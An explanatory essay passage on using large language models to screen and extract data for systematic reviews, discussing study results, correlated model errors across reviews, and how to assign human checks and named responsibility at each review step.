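Review teams can also keep both human reviewers and add a model. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-5 separately judge 251 full papers for three orthopaedic reviews. A senior author settled every disagreement.

The two human reviewers disagreed on seven papers, and GPT-5's decision matched the senior author's on all seven. But ordinary dual review would have sent those papers to the senior author anyway. The added benefit came from seven other papers, on which the reviewers agreed with each other but GPT-5's decision differed. The senior author chose GPT-5's decision on four of these and the reviewers' on three. Without GPT-5, the reviews would have missed one eligible study and included three ineligible ones, such as a study with 19-year-old patients when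 the criteria required patients under 18. GPT-5 cost $5.71 for all three reviews.

Nobody checked the 237 papers on which GPT-5 and both human reviewers agreed, so any mistakes they shared went unnoticed. GPT-5 had also screened the titles and abstracts by itself, so the reviewers would not have seen any eligible study it rejected at that stage. Only 39 of the papers were eligible, too few to reliably estimate how often the model would miss one. Still, the design is promising because the model can flag a reviewer's decision but can't overturn it.

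Having two models check each other and sending only their disagreements to a person leaves that person less to review. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* describes a test of this with GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3-Opus, both long since replaced. On 17 test publications with 23 items each, the models gave the same answer for 342 of 391 items, and 94% of those shared answers were right. A person reviewing only the other 49 items, an eighth of the total, would therefore have missed about 20 wrong answers. Even if the person had settled those 49 perfectly, about 5% of all the answers would still have been wrong.

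When the models disagreed, the researchers also showed each one the other's answer. This produced agreement on 25 of the 49 items, with an accuracy of 76%. If that figure refers to the 25 newly agreed answers, about six were wrong, and a team that stopped checking once the models agreed would have missed them. Showing a person the original disagreement and both models' arguments would be safer. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the number of mistakes they share would still matter most.

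If every extracted number links to its source sentence or table cell, a checker can see within seconds that the Lima paper gives 30 and not −30. These links expose invented numbers and copying mistakes, but they don't reveal results that the system never extracted. They also won't help a checker who makes the same mistake as the system, such as reading a standard error as a standard deviation.

Finally, the team can settle its rules before the run, including the eligibility criteria, the preferred time points, the prompts and what happens when models disagree. This stops people from changing a rule after seeing which version gives the result they want. Laser AI's developers made a similar point in slides presented to the National Academies, saying that automation works only when the task is well specified. They added that the ideal system would ask questions when a protocol is vague. Such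 questions would be especially useful before the run, because a reviewer could decide whether "about a month" includes five weeks without knowing how the answer affects the result.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model as a third reviewer | Mistakes that both people made | Mistakes that the model shares with them |
| Two models cross-checking | Lapses by one model | Misreadings common to both models |
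| Sending disagreements to a person | Disputes that the study report can settle | Anything the earlier reviewers or models agreed on |
| Source link for every number | Invented or miscopied numbers | Omitted results, and numbers the checker also misunderstands |
| Rules fixed before the run | Choices made to suit the result | A bad rule that everyone follows |

These arrangements work best in combination. For example, a team could set the rules, run two models from different companies, send the models' disagreements to a person, and require source links for every number in the main analysis. Blindly checking a sample of the items on which the models agreed would then give some idea of how many shared mistakes remained.

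### One model across many reviews

None of this solves the problem of shared errors when many review teams use the same model. Discordant human reviews are frustrating, but readers can see from the disagreement that something needs checking. Suppose two independent teams each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong. They will disagree on 18% of the items and make the same mistake on only 1%. If both teams instead rely on the same model, which also gets 10% wrong and gives the same answers each time, they will make the same mistake on 10% of the items and never disagree.

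The same thing can happen across a whole field. If 50 reviews each include a trial with an unclear ± sign in a table, and each human team independently has a 10% chance of entering a standard error as a standard deviation, about five reviews will be wrong, and other reviews of the same trials will contradict them. If one model does all 50 reviews, and there is a 10% chance that it consistently makes this error, there is a 90% chance that none of the reviews is wrong and a 10% chance that all of them are. The expected number of mistakes is five in both cases, but in the second a guideline panel could compare several reviews, find that they agree, and become more confident in a shared mistake.

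Human review teams aren't fully independent of each other, since they read the same handbooks and can misread the same confusing abstract, but they make separate decisions about most trials. Automated reviews may lack this independence even when they use different software, because several tools can run on the same underlying model.

Sarkar's alternative to automating individual reviews raises the same issue. Under this proposal, AI would build shared data sets for people to verify, so that a team reviewing malaria treatments for children and another reviewing them for adults don't both have to screen and extract data from the same studies. One wrong number in such a data set would affect both reviews. But people could check it much more thoroughly than they could check each review separately, and one correction could fix both. The benefits seem to outweigh the risk if the data set keeps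 its source links, records every change and alerts the teams that used a corrected number.

Teams that use AI for individual reviews can limit the damage by having a different model do the second check. They should also record the exact model version, as the joint rules require, so that anyone who later discovers a systematic mistake can find the affected reviews. For the most important questions, it would be worth occasionally paying a separate human team to do the review without AI. Its disagreements with the automated reviews could reveal mistakes that another run of the same model would repeat.

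### Matching oversight to the step

Each step needs its own mixture of auditing for factual errors and human responsibility for judgements:

| Step | Audit for factual errors | Handling of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Check that the rules don't contradict each other | A named person explains the main choices |
| Search | Confirm that it finds trials already known to be eligible | An information specialist approves the databases and terms |
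| Screening | Read the rejected records most likely to be eligible, plus a random sample | A named person decides borderline cases, and the team pools the results with and without them |
| Data extraction | Check every number in the main analysis against its source | The protocol ranks eligible results, and the team reruns the analysis with defensible alternatives |
| Risk of bias | Check that the quoted evidence is real and supports the rating | A named person approves the ratings, and the team reruns the analysis without high-risk trials |
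| Pooling | Recalculate with separate software | The team reports other reasonable models |
| Certainty and conclusions | Check every statement against the results | Named authors justify the rating and the wording |

Under the joint rules, authors are responsible for the review, but for open judgements it would help to name the person who made each important decision. Readers would then know whom to ask and could consider that person's interests, and the person would have a reason to check the system's choice properly before approving it. The person should also give a reason for the decision before seeing the pooled result, or it will be hard to tell whether the result influenced the decision.

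A person's approval of the system's risk-of-bias ratings means little if they accept 200 in an hour. The review team could ask that person to rate some of the trials before seeing the system's ratings, and then report how often the two differed and why. Some disagreement is likely, since experienced reviewers disagree about these ratings too. If the two sets of ratings matched on every trial, either the rules were unusually clear or the person's ratings weren't independent of the system's.

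Sensitivity analyses take little extra work once a system has extracted the alternatives, and a full multiverse analysis may be feasible. They are a better use of time than having two people reach agreement on whether five weeks is "about a month", because readers can see whether the choice matters. If the conclusion stays the same under every defensible choice, the team can spend less effort on that judgement and more on checking the numbers.

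### Does checking cancel the gain in speed?

All this checking could take so long that a team might as well do the review by hand. Sarkar reports that at Cochrane, both the software and the people using it needed long training periods, and each review so far has taken longer than it would have by hand.

Sarkar does not report hours, and Cochrane began its pilot with only two review teams, so some of the delay may come from learning unfamiliar software. That part of the delay should shrink with practice, unless each new topic needs just as much preparation. The evidence that automation saves time is not much stronger. Oncoscope reports that its system finished one stage of a review in 34 hours, compared with 763 for trained researchers, but the 763 hours are an estimate. If the estimate is right, a team could add 200 hours of human checking and still finish that stage in less than a third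 of the time.

Automated review is usually compared with review by two people, so even thorough checking can save work. If one person repeats everything the model does, the team needs only about half the human hours of dual review, plus time to settle disagreements. The saving may not be worth losing the second person's independent reading if the model and the remaining reviewer tend to make the same mistakes. In a rapid review, one person often screens alone, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as the second reviewer in such cases. If the team reads every record that either the person or the model keeps, adding the model can't increase the number of missed studies, though it will add some reading.

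Checking is also only part of the delay. In an August 2026 editorial, Sarkar reported that Cochrane's median time from submission to publication was 11.9 months in January and 8.6 months in July, against a target of six months. Skipping a two-week audit would make little difference to a review that then spends eight months in editing and peer review. The audit might shorten that period if it removed mistakes that reviewers would otherwise have to find.

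These replies don't justify every use of AI. A team with five short trials could probably extract the data by hand in less time than it would take to set up and validate a tool. Flemyng accepts that a tool may not be worth using if it still slows the work after training and support.
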